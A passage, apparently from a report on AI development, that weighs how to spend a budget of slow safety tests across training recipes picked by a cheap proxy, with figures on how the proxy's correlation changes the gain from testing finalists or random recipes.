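| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Slow tests beyond the first few add almost nothing when the proxy is good, but a lot when it is mediocre. At a correlation of 0.5 between the proxy and the slow judgment, slow-testing three finalists gains 1.9 standard deviations, more than the 1.7 from slow-testing 13 recipes chosen at random. At 0.2, slow-testing five finalists gains nearly as much as slow-testing those 13.

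The developer does not know which row applies, and testing only finalists is a poor way to find out because the correlation is much lower among them than across all the recipes. Suppose the budget covers five slow tests, or about 500 person-days. Using one of them on a recipe chosen at random from the other 145 would reduce expected safety by less than 0.1 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.5. After several searches, these random tests would begin to show how well the proxy works across the whole range.
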